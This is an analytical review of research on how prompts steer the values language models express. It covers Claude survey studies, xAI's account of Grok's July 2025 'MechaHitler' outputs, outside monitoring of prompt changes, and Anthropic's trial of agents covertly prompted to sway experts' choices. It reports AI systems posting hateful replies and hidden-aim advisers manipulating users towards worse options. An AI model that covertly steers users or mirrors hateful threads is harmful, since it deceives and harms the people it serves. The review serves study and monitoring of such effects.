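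Claude's direct answers were most like those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with correlations of about 0.85, while the United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10. The highest national average was 9.02, and a country could average 10 only if every respondent chose 10. Claude usually gave the same answer all five times, so it resembles a single respondent with firm opinions, and many such people would also fall outside the range.

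To vary the culture, Pourdavood began each request for advice with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of twelve countries. The advice hardly changed. The average shift in score was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's shift was statistically significant. The score stayed the same in three quarters of the comparisons. When it did change, it moved towards the country's own average 60% of the time.

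This doesn't contradict the results for nationality prompts. A parent in Egypt who asks what to do about a son isn't asking for the average Egyptian opinion, and may well have written to Claude to hear a different one. The test was also fairly insensitive, because it used one wording of each scenario and collected only one reply per scenario and country. Pourdavood calls the cue minimal and says richer prompts might produce larger shifts.

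Pourdavood also asked the direct questions without the system prompt, which had told Claude that it was completing a survey and should choose the option that best represented its view. Refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4%, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the prompt, the answers were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.98). Pourdavood concludes that the values are in the model rather than the prompt. That is reasonable for this prompt, which gave Claude permission to answer and recommended no values, but the test doesn't show whether a prompt that recommends values would change the answers.

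### Labels and answer order

A researcher who has fixed the question, language and identity still has to decide how to present the options. In a case Lin describes, researchers relabelled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, measured such effects against the choices that adults in Chile, France and Brazil had made between pairs of policy proposals. They gave three open models the same pairs, along with each person's age, sex and position on a numbered left–right scale, and the models answered A or B. When the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, between 12.3% and 31.2% of the models' choices changed. The temperature was zero, so random sampling does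 not explain the changes, and the models were responding partly to the order of the proposals.

The researchers also tested a smaller change on one model, Qwen3-32B. They added labels to the ends of the political scale in the description of the person. In the Chilean version, 1 was now labelled extreme left and 10 extreme right. The answer options stayed the same. The labels changed 28.1% of the choices in Chile, 20.5% in France and 22.4% in Brazil.

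Labelling the scale also changed the apparent politics of the simulated Chileans. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia calculated how strongly each proposal divided left from right among real and simulated people, then correlated the two sets of results. With bare numbers, the correlation for Chile was −0.44, so the simulated left tended to favour what the real right favoured. With labels, it was 0.41. The French correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.83. A researcher who had used only bare numbers might have concluded that the model reversed left and right in Chile and got French politics roughly right, when much of the problem was the unlabelled scale.

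They tried the labels only after seeing the first results, and on only one model, so other models may react differently. The labels also did not remove the effect of position. In France, the labels raised the model's agreement with the matched individuals by 12.1 percentage points when the proposals were in one order and lowered it by 6.0 points when they were in the other, so a test of only one order could have shown either an improvement or a decline.

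## Changes to the prompts of deployed systems

Companies change the instructions of chatbots in daily use, and those changes provide evidence beyond what researchers get from their own tests. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the bot's instructions and described how it traced the behaviour to particular lines.

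### The lines that xAI blamed

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that an update had unexpectedly given Grok deprecated instructions. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, and ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. In a passage that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reproduces, xAI says the fault was in code upstream of the bot and unrelated to the underlying language model. If so, only the text the model received changed.

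xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the result, which blames three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

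According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to write an engaging reply, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. xAI singled out the line about tone and context. That line doesn't prescribe any value and would presumably do no harm in a thread about gardening, but it amounted to an instruction to be hateful when the thread was full of hateful posts.

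### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

People outside xAI could only compare Grok's posts before and after the update. The posts differed sharply, but the update was not the only change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI also revised Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* connects the incident with the "politically incorrect" line and an instruction to be "anti-woke", neither of which is among the three lines xAI named. All these changes happened within a few days, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which account is right.

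Musk gave another explanation in a post quoted by Maginative. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model (the trained model underneath the prompt). This is compatible with xAI's statement, because a prompt's effect depends on the model. The old instructions may well have set off the behaviour, but they might have been harmless in a model with different training.

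The users may have changed too. Once a chatbot is in the news for offensive replies, more people will try to provoke them. Suppose Grok gives a hateful reply to 10% of posts that bait it and 0.1% of other posts. If the share of baiting posts rises from 1% to 20%, the overall rate of hateful replies rises from 0.2% to 2.1% with no change in the prompt.

Selective reporting makes even this rate hard to estimate. People share screenshots of the worst replies and ignore thousands of dull ones, so the number of notorious posts is poor evidence of how common such replies were. xAI also deleted offensive replies, so any later count would have been too low.

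The end of the episode shows no more clearly than its start whether the prompt lines caused the behaviour, because xAI did more than remove them. It switched off the whole bot and, according to Wccftech, restored safety measures as well as reversing the update. The incident also changed what Grok could find online. According to a later xAI statement quoted by Willison, when users asked Grok 4, the next version, for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes returned the "MechaHitler" meme. Someone who saw only that answer might have thought the old instructions had been restored.

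### Why removing lines is stronger, and how it can mislead

An ablation avoids most of these problems. The company can delete one line of the prompt while keeping the model, the rest of the code, and the input posts the same. If hateful replies then become rarer, the cause can't be a new kind of user or a change of model. This is the kind of evidence a text claim needs, though it is not enough for a value claim.

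xAI's explanation does not say which posts it used, how many times it ran each one, or how much the replies improved. Those details matter because there are at least two ways to get an ablation wrong.

One mistake is to choose the test posts because their replies were bad and then run them only without the suspect line. Suppose a certain kind of post gets an offensive reply 20% of the time, with or without the line. A company that collects the offensive cases and reruns each of them once without the line will get acceptable replies 80% of the time, and may conclude that the line caused the offensive ones. It also needs to rerun the same posts with the line in place, which would give the same 80%.

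The other mistake is to assume that lines act separately. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, a company that removes only one line at a time will see no change and wrongly conclude that neither line causes it. If the behaviour needs both lines, removing either one will stop it, and each will look like the whole cause. Three suspect lines can be kept or removed in only eight combinations, so testing them all takes little effort.

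### Monitoring from outside

Ablations require access to the prompt, which outsiders often lack. A few weeks before the July incident, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Kröger and Barkett (2025) could not include that case in their experiments for *Don't Change My View* because the altered prompt never became public. They propose that outsiders monitor the model's answers instead.

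The method uses a fixed set of questions on a sensitive topic. The monitor sends each question to the system several times, stores the answers, and repeats this later. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor averages the lists in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

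The monitor also needs to know how much similarity to expect by chance if nothing has changed. For each question, it mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the similarity. It does this many times:

p = (number of shuffles with similarity at or below the observed one) / (number of shuffles)

The monitor flags a change if p is below 0.05. Levin and colleagues had designed this test to detect whether someone was using another company's system prompt without permission.

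Kröger and Barkett tried the test on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, using prompt changes they made themselves. In some cases they added a religious identity to a short system prompt. In others they assigned the model a belief in a conspiracy theory, told it not to mention the belief, and asked only general political questions. Across these models, the test flagged 407 of 417 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons where nothing had changed. It also made no errors in 50 comparisons using Grok 4's much longer public prompt, though these all involved a single altered version.

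Because the monitor asks fixed questions, its results, unlike the Grok evidence, don't depend on who is using the chatbot and aren't selected for the worst replies. But a new model would trigger the alarm just as a new prompt would. Trivial edits can also trigger it. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. An alarm therefore supports only a difference claim, and a weak one, because the difference may not involve values. Kröger and Barkett suggest following up with methods that identify the political position of the answers. A labelling model with a checklist of values could serve a similar purpose.

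Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Someone who tests ten topics every day at the 0.05 threshold runs 70 tests a week and should expect three or four alarms from chance alone. Rare checks can miss a brief change. A single weekly check would have had only about a 10% chance of falling within the 16 hours of the Grok update. And if xAI was right about the prompt's line on tone and context, calm questions in a fresh conversation might have missed the worst responses, so the monitor would also need to test replies in threads with hostile posts.

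### Assigning an agent's leanings by coin flip

A company can measure a prompt's effect better by randomly assigning users to two prompts that run at the same time, so that any news story or model update affects both groups alike. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran such a trial at Anthropic, which published it as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, but they worked on a set task rather than their own projects.

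Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating what an advisory programme had done for the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*). Along the way, participants had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these decisions, including whether to measure success as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

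A coin flip determined which option a participant's agent would favour in each decision, including the final recommendation. A system prompt instructed the agent to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know about the coin flips or the prompt.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This means about 86% chose a given option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

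The 72-point difference is between two opposite leans, so it doesn't show how far either lean moved people from what they would have done with an ordinary agent. An agent with no instructions would not have been a neutral control, because when the researchers ran one, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.069). With only one recommendation per participant, the trial could not measure this effect precisely. However, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They registered their main analyses in advance, though only after 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for a gap of 72 points, but it is a reason for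 more caution about the borderline results.

An agent may not favour an option even when its prompt tells it to, so its output needs to be checked. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) added an anti-immigration belief to the prompts of two coding agents that were estimating how immigration affects support for social policy. Both agents' estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, which was not a detectable shift.

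There is partial evidence of such a check in Anthropic's trial. Cornelißen reports that in 77% of decisions the agent voiced its side before the participant had taken one, so the researchers did look at when the agent spoke up. In the other 23%, it may have voiced the assigned lean later or never, so the figure doesn't give the total share of decisions in which it did so.

For the analytical decisions, the result itself largely makes up for the missing figure. Participants never saw the system prompt, so the coin flip could affect their choices only through the agent's behaviour. That behaviour need not have been advice, though. An agent that writes the code can calculate yield per hectare without recommending it, and the participant may leave it unchanged. The figure matters more for the final recommendation, where a weak effect could mean either that participants resisted the agent or that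 the agent seldom tried to persuade them.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the work. The trial measured what people decided, not which values the agent expressed. The leans also concerned particular analytical choices, such as whether to weight farms equally or by production. That choice affects whose results count, but nobody told the agent to care about fairness or small farmers, or tested whether its lean spread to other subjects. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on things that matter to them.

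The trial shows why a prompt change can matter even if users never notice it. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, while 77% repeated its arguments. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen adds that nobody suspected the agent's position had come from the experimenters.

An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), comes closer to everyday advice. In it, 233 people rated their options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers, assigned at random. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and one had the same aim and also used established influence tactics. The neutral adviser's group shows how much ratings change after ordinary advice. The advisers with hidden aims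 shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in decisions about purchases, and by up to 20 in emotional matters such as a fight with a close friend. In the friendship case, the worse options included avoidance and self-blame, so the advice involved values. But a change in the user's preference is an indirect measure of the values the adviser expressed, so a study of steering would also have to score the adviser's messages.

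## Experiments that name a value or persona in the prompt

The most direct way to change the values a model expresses is to name a value in the prompt. In two studies from 2024, this seemed to work badly. In *DailyDilemmas*, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, a model chooses between two actions that serve different values. System prompts largely failed to change which values GPT-4-turbo favoured. In the other study, words for unrelated values moved models' answers more than the word for the relevant value did. Most newer experiments report large effects, including some on models older than GPT-4-turbo, but they score different things, from questionnaire ratings to free text.

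### Questionnaire answers

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, used a longer version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with three portraits for each of 19 narrower values. They gave it to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The control prompt only asked the model to rate how much the person in each portrait was like it. The "value anchor" prompt added "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Other prompts supplied a name, demographic details or a short invented biography. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times per prompt at each of two temperatures.

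The researchers wanted to know whether 300 completed questionnaires would resemble those of a human population, in which people who care a lot about stimulation tend to care less about conformity. They drew a map of the 19 values, placing two values closer together the more strongly their scores correlated. They then rotated this map to fit one drawn from 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a total of 0 would be a perfect fit. At temperature zero, GPT-4's total was 0.92 with the control prompt and 0.23 with value anchors. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding totals were 0.61 and 0.10.

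The control prompt was almost certain to do badly on this measure. Correlations between values appear only if respondents differ, and 300 runs of one prompt at temperature zero are close to one respondent copied 300 times. Giving each run a different identity creates the needed variation. For GPT-4, invented biographies worked nearly as well as value anchors (0.25), so naming a value may have added little. But for Gemini, value anchors did much better than biographies (0.11 against 0.39).

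In a further analysis, the anchored value got the highest score in five of the six models, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle came next, and values further round the circle scored lower. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the rest of the pattern must have come from the model. It could have learned the pattern from how people write about what matters to them, or from texts about Schwartz's theory.

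Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on the named value itself. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same questionnaire after assigning it a personality, such as an individual who values power, "characterised by dominance, riches, certainty". Each of Schwartz's ten values had one such persona and a reverse persona who did not hold the value. The control persona was "a neutral individual". They ran each prompt 300 times at a temperature of 1.

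Every named value scored higher than it did under the neutral persona, and every reversed value scored lower. Hyland and colleagues report t-statistics, which grow with the number of runs. Multiplying them by √(2/300) removes the effect of sample size and gives increases from 1.6 standard deviations (for tolerance) to 12.7 (for tradition). These increases are very large partly because the standard deviation here is the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, which is small. They can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.38σ gap between two Claude models, which is based on the variation between real conversations.

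The researchers also compared the personas' scores with the median scores of people from 49 cultural groups. The persona that valued security scored well above the neutral persona on the security of society, but still below the human median. A prompt can thus greatly raise a model's score on a value and still leave it below the scores of most people.

Some of the personas were odd because the researchers chose many of the descriptive words with a dictionary database and a measure of word similarity. The hedonist was "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", yet scored far higher on hedonism than the neutral persona. The word "hedonism" probably caused most of that difference. The persona that did not value achievement was described as "incapable" and "stupid", and it gave nearly every portrait one of the lowest ratings. Hyland and colleagues call this persona unsuccessful,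 but its achievement score fell significantly, so a test of the named value alone would have counted it as a success.

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, compared ways of writing the prompt. The second-person version began "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to", followed by the value. The third-person version introduced the answers as those of such a person. The researchers put each version in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, with or without a definition of the value. The models rated 40 portraits one at a time, and the researchers repeated this 50 times. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated, for each value:

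C = mean rating of portraits of the target value − mean rating of all other portraits

The table shows the average of C over Schwartz's ten values, in English.

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, no definition | Gemini 1.5 Flash, definition | GPT-4o, no definition | GPT-4o, definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, second person | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| System, third person | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
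| User, second person | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| User, third person | – | – | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A dash means the model gave too few valid answers for the researchers to continue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave enough valid answers only with third-person system prompts, scoring 0.63 with definitions and 0.68 without them.

Although the experiment has no control prompt, an average score of 0.6 or 0.8 is clear evidence that the prompts worked. A model that ignored them would score above zero on the values it already rated highly and below zero on the others, so its ten scores would average about zero. For any single value, however, C reflects both the prompt's effect and the model's existing preference.

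No single wording was best for every model. GPT-4o's scores were 0.06 to 0.08 higher when the instruction was in the user's message rather than the system prompt, while placement made little difference to Gemini. Adding a definition of the value raised Gemini's scores by 0.04 to 0.09 and hardly changed GPT-4o's. Definitions may help partly by supplying vocabulary from the questionnaire. For example, the definition of power mentions wealth and authority, which are also the subjects of the questionnaire's portraits of power-seeking people. Scores were lower in Japanese than in English. With a third-person system prompt and no definition, Gemini scored 0.34 in Japanese, about half its English score.

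### Replies to conversations and dilemmas

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, scored conversational replies instead of ratings. They had a small open model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, write the next turn in 1,000 short everyday dialogues. The control prompt asked for a short response. The treatment prompt asked for one "that aligns with the value" and named one of Schwartz's ten values. A labelling model checked whether that value was present at the end of the dialogue, both before and after the new turn was added.

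Each dialogue then falls into one of four groups. The value can be gained (G), retained (R), lost (L) or absent both times (N). The score for a value is:

S = G + R − L − 0.5N

Abbo and Belpaeme rescale S so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. Self-direction improved most. The labelling model found it in 310 of the original dialogues and not in the other 690. With the control prompt, the replies gained it in 175 dialogues, retained it in 192, lost it in 118 and left it absent in 515:

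S = 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5 = −8.5

Losing all 310 and gaining none would give the worst possible score, −310 − 345 = −655. The best is 1,000, so the rescaled score is (−8.5 + 655) / (1,000 + 655) = 0.39. With the treatment prompt, the counts were 550, 292, 18 and 140, so S was 754 and the rescaled score was 0.85.

The rescaled score simplifies to (2R + 1.5G) / (2 × 310 + 1.5 × 690), which is the share of dialogues that end up with the value, with slightly more weight on those that already had it. The unweighted share, which gives almost the same result, rose from 36.7% to 84.2%.

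Averaged over the ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Universalism improved by only 0.12, but it started at 0.81, so it had little room to rise. Conformity rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, even though it could have risen much further.

The labelling model is a weak point. It was right 52% of the time on test data when classifying texts as supporting self-direction, opposing it or doing neither. Random errors would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. But if the labelling model is sensitive to words such as "independent", a model prompted with "self-direction" can score higher by using such words, whatever advice it gives.

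In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can set the strength of a value as well as its direction. They put 500 questions to ten models. In one question, the model has to choose between giving money to charity and keeping it for a luxury it has been saving for. The prompt told the model that it was a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 targets, such as the welfare of people close to them. The targets included Schwartz's values, moral concerns, duties and rights. The control was the question alone.

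In the experiment, Gemma 3 ranked each reply among five reference texts whose scores were already known. It did this three times with different reference texts, and the researchers converted the ranks into a score from −10 to 10. They used rankings instead of direct ratings because rankings produced less disagreement between models. When different models rated a set of texts directly, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value 48% of the time. Ranking the texts against one another reduced this to 29%.

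The effect of prompting varied by value and by model. Prompts strengthened hedonism more easily than they weakened it. Security was already high in the control replies, so it mostly moved down. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a long way both up and down, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet often stayed close to their control scores, especially when prompted to reject a value. When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target dominated.

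A small shift in expressed values can have several causes. When the prompt for the charity question described someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, Claude declined to take on the role. Phi-4 answered but proposed splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Neither reply expresses the requested value, but a developer would want to know whether the model refused the instruction or compromised on it.

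The models could also express a lack of conformity, but a prompt that named conformity directly did not bring it out. In a smaller test, models told to reject conformity scored 4.7 on average, compared with 7.1 when told to value it. When Kim and colleagues instead told the models to reject its two components, conformity to rules and conformity to other people's expectations, the conformity score fell to −1.7.

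The situational prompts in *Do LLMs Have Values?* describe a person's circumstances without naming a value. They vary the pressure from four sources (money, social norms, danger to the community and hierarchy) over five levels each. The model then answers World Values Survey questions, and the researchers convert its answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Pressure from social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and pressure from hierarchy six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while those for universalism and benevolence changed little.

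The study treats a model's answers as a cloud of points and describes a prompt's effect by the cloud's spread and the direction in which its centre shifts. This distinction is useful because a prompt that only makes a model erratic will widen the cloud, whereas one that steers it will move the centre. However, the study measures both on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar profiles together but distorts distances and angles. It also defines the direction as the angle of the line from the model's centre to the human average, rather than the line along which the prompt moved the model. It would be simpler to subtract the ten control scores from the ten treatment scores.

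The researchers also sorted the values of two small models into those a prompt could shift far enough and those that needed further training. On a second dataset, a prompt was enough in four of the five cases they had assigned to training. The paper is also inconsistent about power in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A table lists it as needing training, but according to the text, a prompt raised it from 0.44 to 0.85. These results are a reason not to treat resistance to one set of prompts as a permanent feature of a value.

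### Why the results disagree

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that newer models are better at following instructions about values. Rozen and colleagues got their results with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4-turbo, and Abbo and Belpaeme used a model with only 13 billion parameters. Claude 4 Sonnet is newer than both and was among the hardest to steer. A model's generation may still matter, but testing this would require running the same prompts and dilemmas on old and new models.

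The strength of the prompt probably explains more. Telling a model that it is a person who attaches extreme importance to power leaves little doubt about what the experimenter wants. Weaker cues have smaller effects. In one test, Kim and colleagues replaced the explicit description with three statements that a user had supposedly made or agreed with, and the largest shifts shrank. Similarly, telling a model to answer as someone from a country had a larger effect than having a user mention living there. Placement in the system prompt is unlikely to explain the failure in *DailyDilemmas*, since moving the instruction changed GPT-4o's questionnaire scores by less than a tenth of the scale.

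The measured effect of a prompt also depends on the format of the outcome. On a questionnaire, a model can rate power highly without giving anything up. A dilemma forces a choice, which changes only if the prompt affects the model enough to outweigh its reasons for the other option. If a user asks whether to report a colleague who padded an expenses claim, a model told to value loyalty may write much more sympathetically about the colleague and still advise the user to report it. A labelling model would record more loyalty in the reply, but a count of the choices would show no effect.

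Conformity illustrates the gap between questionnaires and free text. In Hyland and colleagues' questionnaire, the reverse persona lowered the two conformity scores by 6.0 and 7.4 standard deviations. In free text, conformity improved least in Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment and barely changed under Kim and colleagues' direct prompts. The comparison is only suggestive because these experiments used different models and units.

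The remaining explanation, overlap between the prompt and the outcome, matters most for interpreting the very large effects. Suppose an experimenter tells the bakery adviser that it values encouragement, then asks how much it values encouragement. The adviser will almost certainly give a high rating, but that rating is little help in predicting whether it will still mention the rent.

| Experiment | What the prompt supplies | What the experiment scores | Overlap |
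|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland and colleagues | A value's name and three descriptive words | How well portraits of that value fit the assigned personality | Very high |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | A value's name, sometimes with a definition | Ratings of portraits of that value, compared with the rest | High |
| Rozen and colleagues | A phrase describing one value | Correlations among 19 values | High for the named value, lower for the others |
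| Abbo and Belpaeme | A value's name | Whether a labelling model finds the value in a reply | Moderate |
| Kim and colleagues | A description of a value and a strength | How strongly a reply to a separate question supports the value | Lower |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* (situational prompts) | A person's circumstances | Survey answers converted into ten values | Low |

Hyland and colleagues' test comes closest to the bakery example. Its instructions ask how much each statement reflects the personality the model has been given. A model assigned a personality "characterised by dominance" can give a high rating to a portrait of someone who seeks control over others just by comparing the two texts. This takes some understanding of language, but it tests reading comprehension more than how the model would advise anyone.

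Rozen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by taking their anchor phrases from a different questionnaire. This avoids repeating the items word for word, but the meaning still overlaps. One anchor is "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close", and one portrait describes a person who finds it important to take care of people they are close to. The change in the anchored value is therefore weak evidence of steering. Changes in values the prompt did not mention are better evidence, though neighbouring values also have related meanings.

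Free-text answers reduce the overlap but don't remove it. A model can answer the charity question by saying it cares deeply about others, and a judge looking for benevolence will find it. But Kim and colleagues found that prompts worked about as well on questions unrelated to the target value as on related ones, so the effects don't depend on the question raising the same subject. In *DailyDilemmas*, the model has to choose an action, so it has less opportunity to succeed by repeating the prompt. That may largely explain why system prompts looked so weak there, but experiments with less overlap also tend to use harder outcome formats, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

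The newer questionnaire results do address the other 2024 finding, that unrelated value words could have more effect than relevant ones. They show that on questionnaires it matters which value the prompt names. Sakamoto and colleagues' score is high only if the model rates portraits of the named value above the others, and Rozen and colleagues found that values scored lower the further they were from the named one.

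The free-text evidence is weaker on this point because the control prompts named no value. Any request to express a value might make a reply more earnest or opinionated, and a labelling model might then assign it several values. Abbo and Belpaeme generated replies for all ten values, so they could check this by counting how often replies to prompts asking for tradition are labelled with self-direction. If that happened nearly as often as when the prompt asked for self-direction, most of the rise from 0.39 to 0.85 would have little to do with which value the prompt named.

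## Telling the effect of a value from the effect of its wording

Most steering experiments compare a prompt that names a value with one that names none. This comparison can show that the prompt's text changed the model's output, but showing that the value itself caused the change requires separating its effect from that of its wording.

### Every edit changes several things

The bakery adviser's extra sentence, "Be warm and encouraging", requests warmth, but it also adds length, a command and two adjectives. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes both what the experimenter wants to change and the wording used to express it. Every prompt edit is compound in this sense, since any request for warmth has to be worded in some way.

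Medical researchers have a similar difficulty. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of mothers who start breastfeeding. Some stop within three months and others continue, and some supplement with other milk. A study of how starting to breastfeed affects a baby's weight is therefore a study of several treatments.

This does no harm if all the versions have the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance. For prompts, it means that every wording that asks for warmth would produce the same distribution of replies to a given message. If the assumption fails, the estimate is ambiguous because it compares different treatments under the same label, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains.

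Suppose three researchers each write a different sentence asking for warmth, and the sentences raise the share of encouraging replies by 30, 12 and 3 percentage points. Each researcher may have measured their own sentence's effect perfectly, but "the effect of asking for warmth" still has no single value. Running more conversations would make the three estimates more precise without explaining why they differ. The researchers could report the average, 15 points, but adding a fourth sentence would probably change it.

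Yang and colleagues list three ways the causal inference literature handles a treatment that has several versions. A researcher can define the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. With prompts, a definition that narrow covers only a single text, which leaves the researcher with the text claim. The other two options require finding out how much wording matters.

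### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues ask whether changing an attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, affects a model's answers more than rewording the prompt does. They make two altered copies of each prompt, one with the attribute changed and one that GPT-5.2 rewords without changing its meaning. If both edits change the answers equally, there is no evidence that the attribute has an effect of its own.

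The rewording has to be about as large as the targeted edit, because larger rewordings change more answers. When the researchers reworded 5% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in a set of medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of the cases. When they reworded 60%, it changed its answer in 14%. They therefore measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes and give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that matches it. One case describes a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and the matched paraphrase changes a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

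The simplest outcome to measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. Yang and colleagues took 919 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender matters clinically. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after a gender swap and in 14.1% after a matched paraphrase. Chance could easily explain the difference of about seven cases. Without the paraphrase comparison, 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer less often, in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Gender thus had a small effect of its own in the larger model, though paraphrasing alone would account for most of the flips.

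Flip rates miss any change in a model's probabilities that leaves its answer the same. The researchers therefore also compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer before the edit (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the possible answers. The JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the JSD is 0.021, but the more likely answer is still "yes". If it lowers the probability from 55% to 45%, the more likely answer changes to "no", although the JSD is only 0.007.

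For each case, the researchers subtract one divergence from the other:

Δ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average Δ is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are finely balanced and will shift after any edit. Subtracting within each case removes much of that variation.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes to a patient's gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, such as whether to visit a clinic. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases, or added expressive language. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing,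 all involving expressive language and the smaller model, and they came from two of the questions. No gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

In a separate analysis, the researchers drew ten answers per prompt and compared each edit's effect with the model's ordinary variation between runs. The effect exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, rerunning the same two prompts can show at most that changing the text affected the answers, not whether the value or its wording was responsible.

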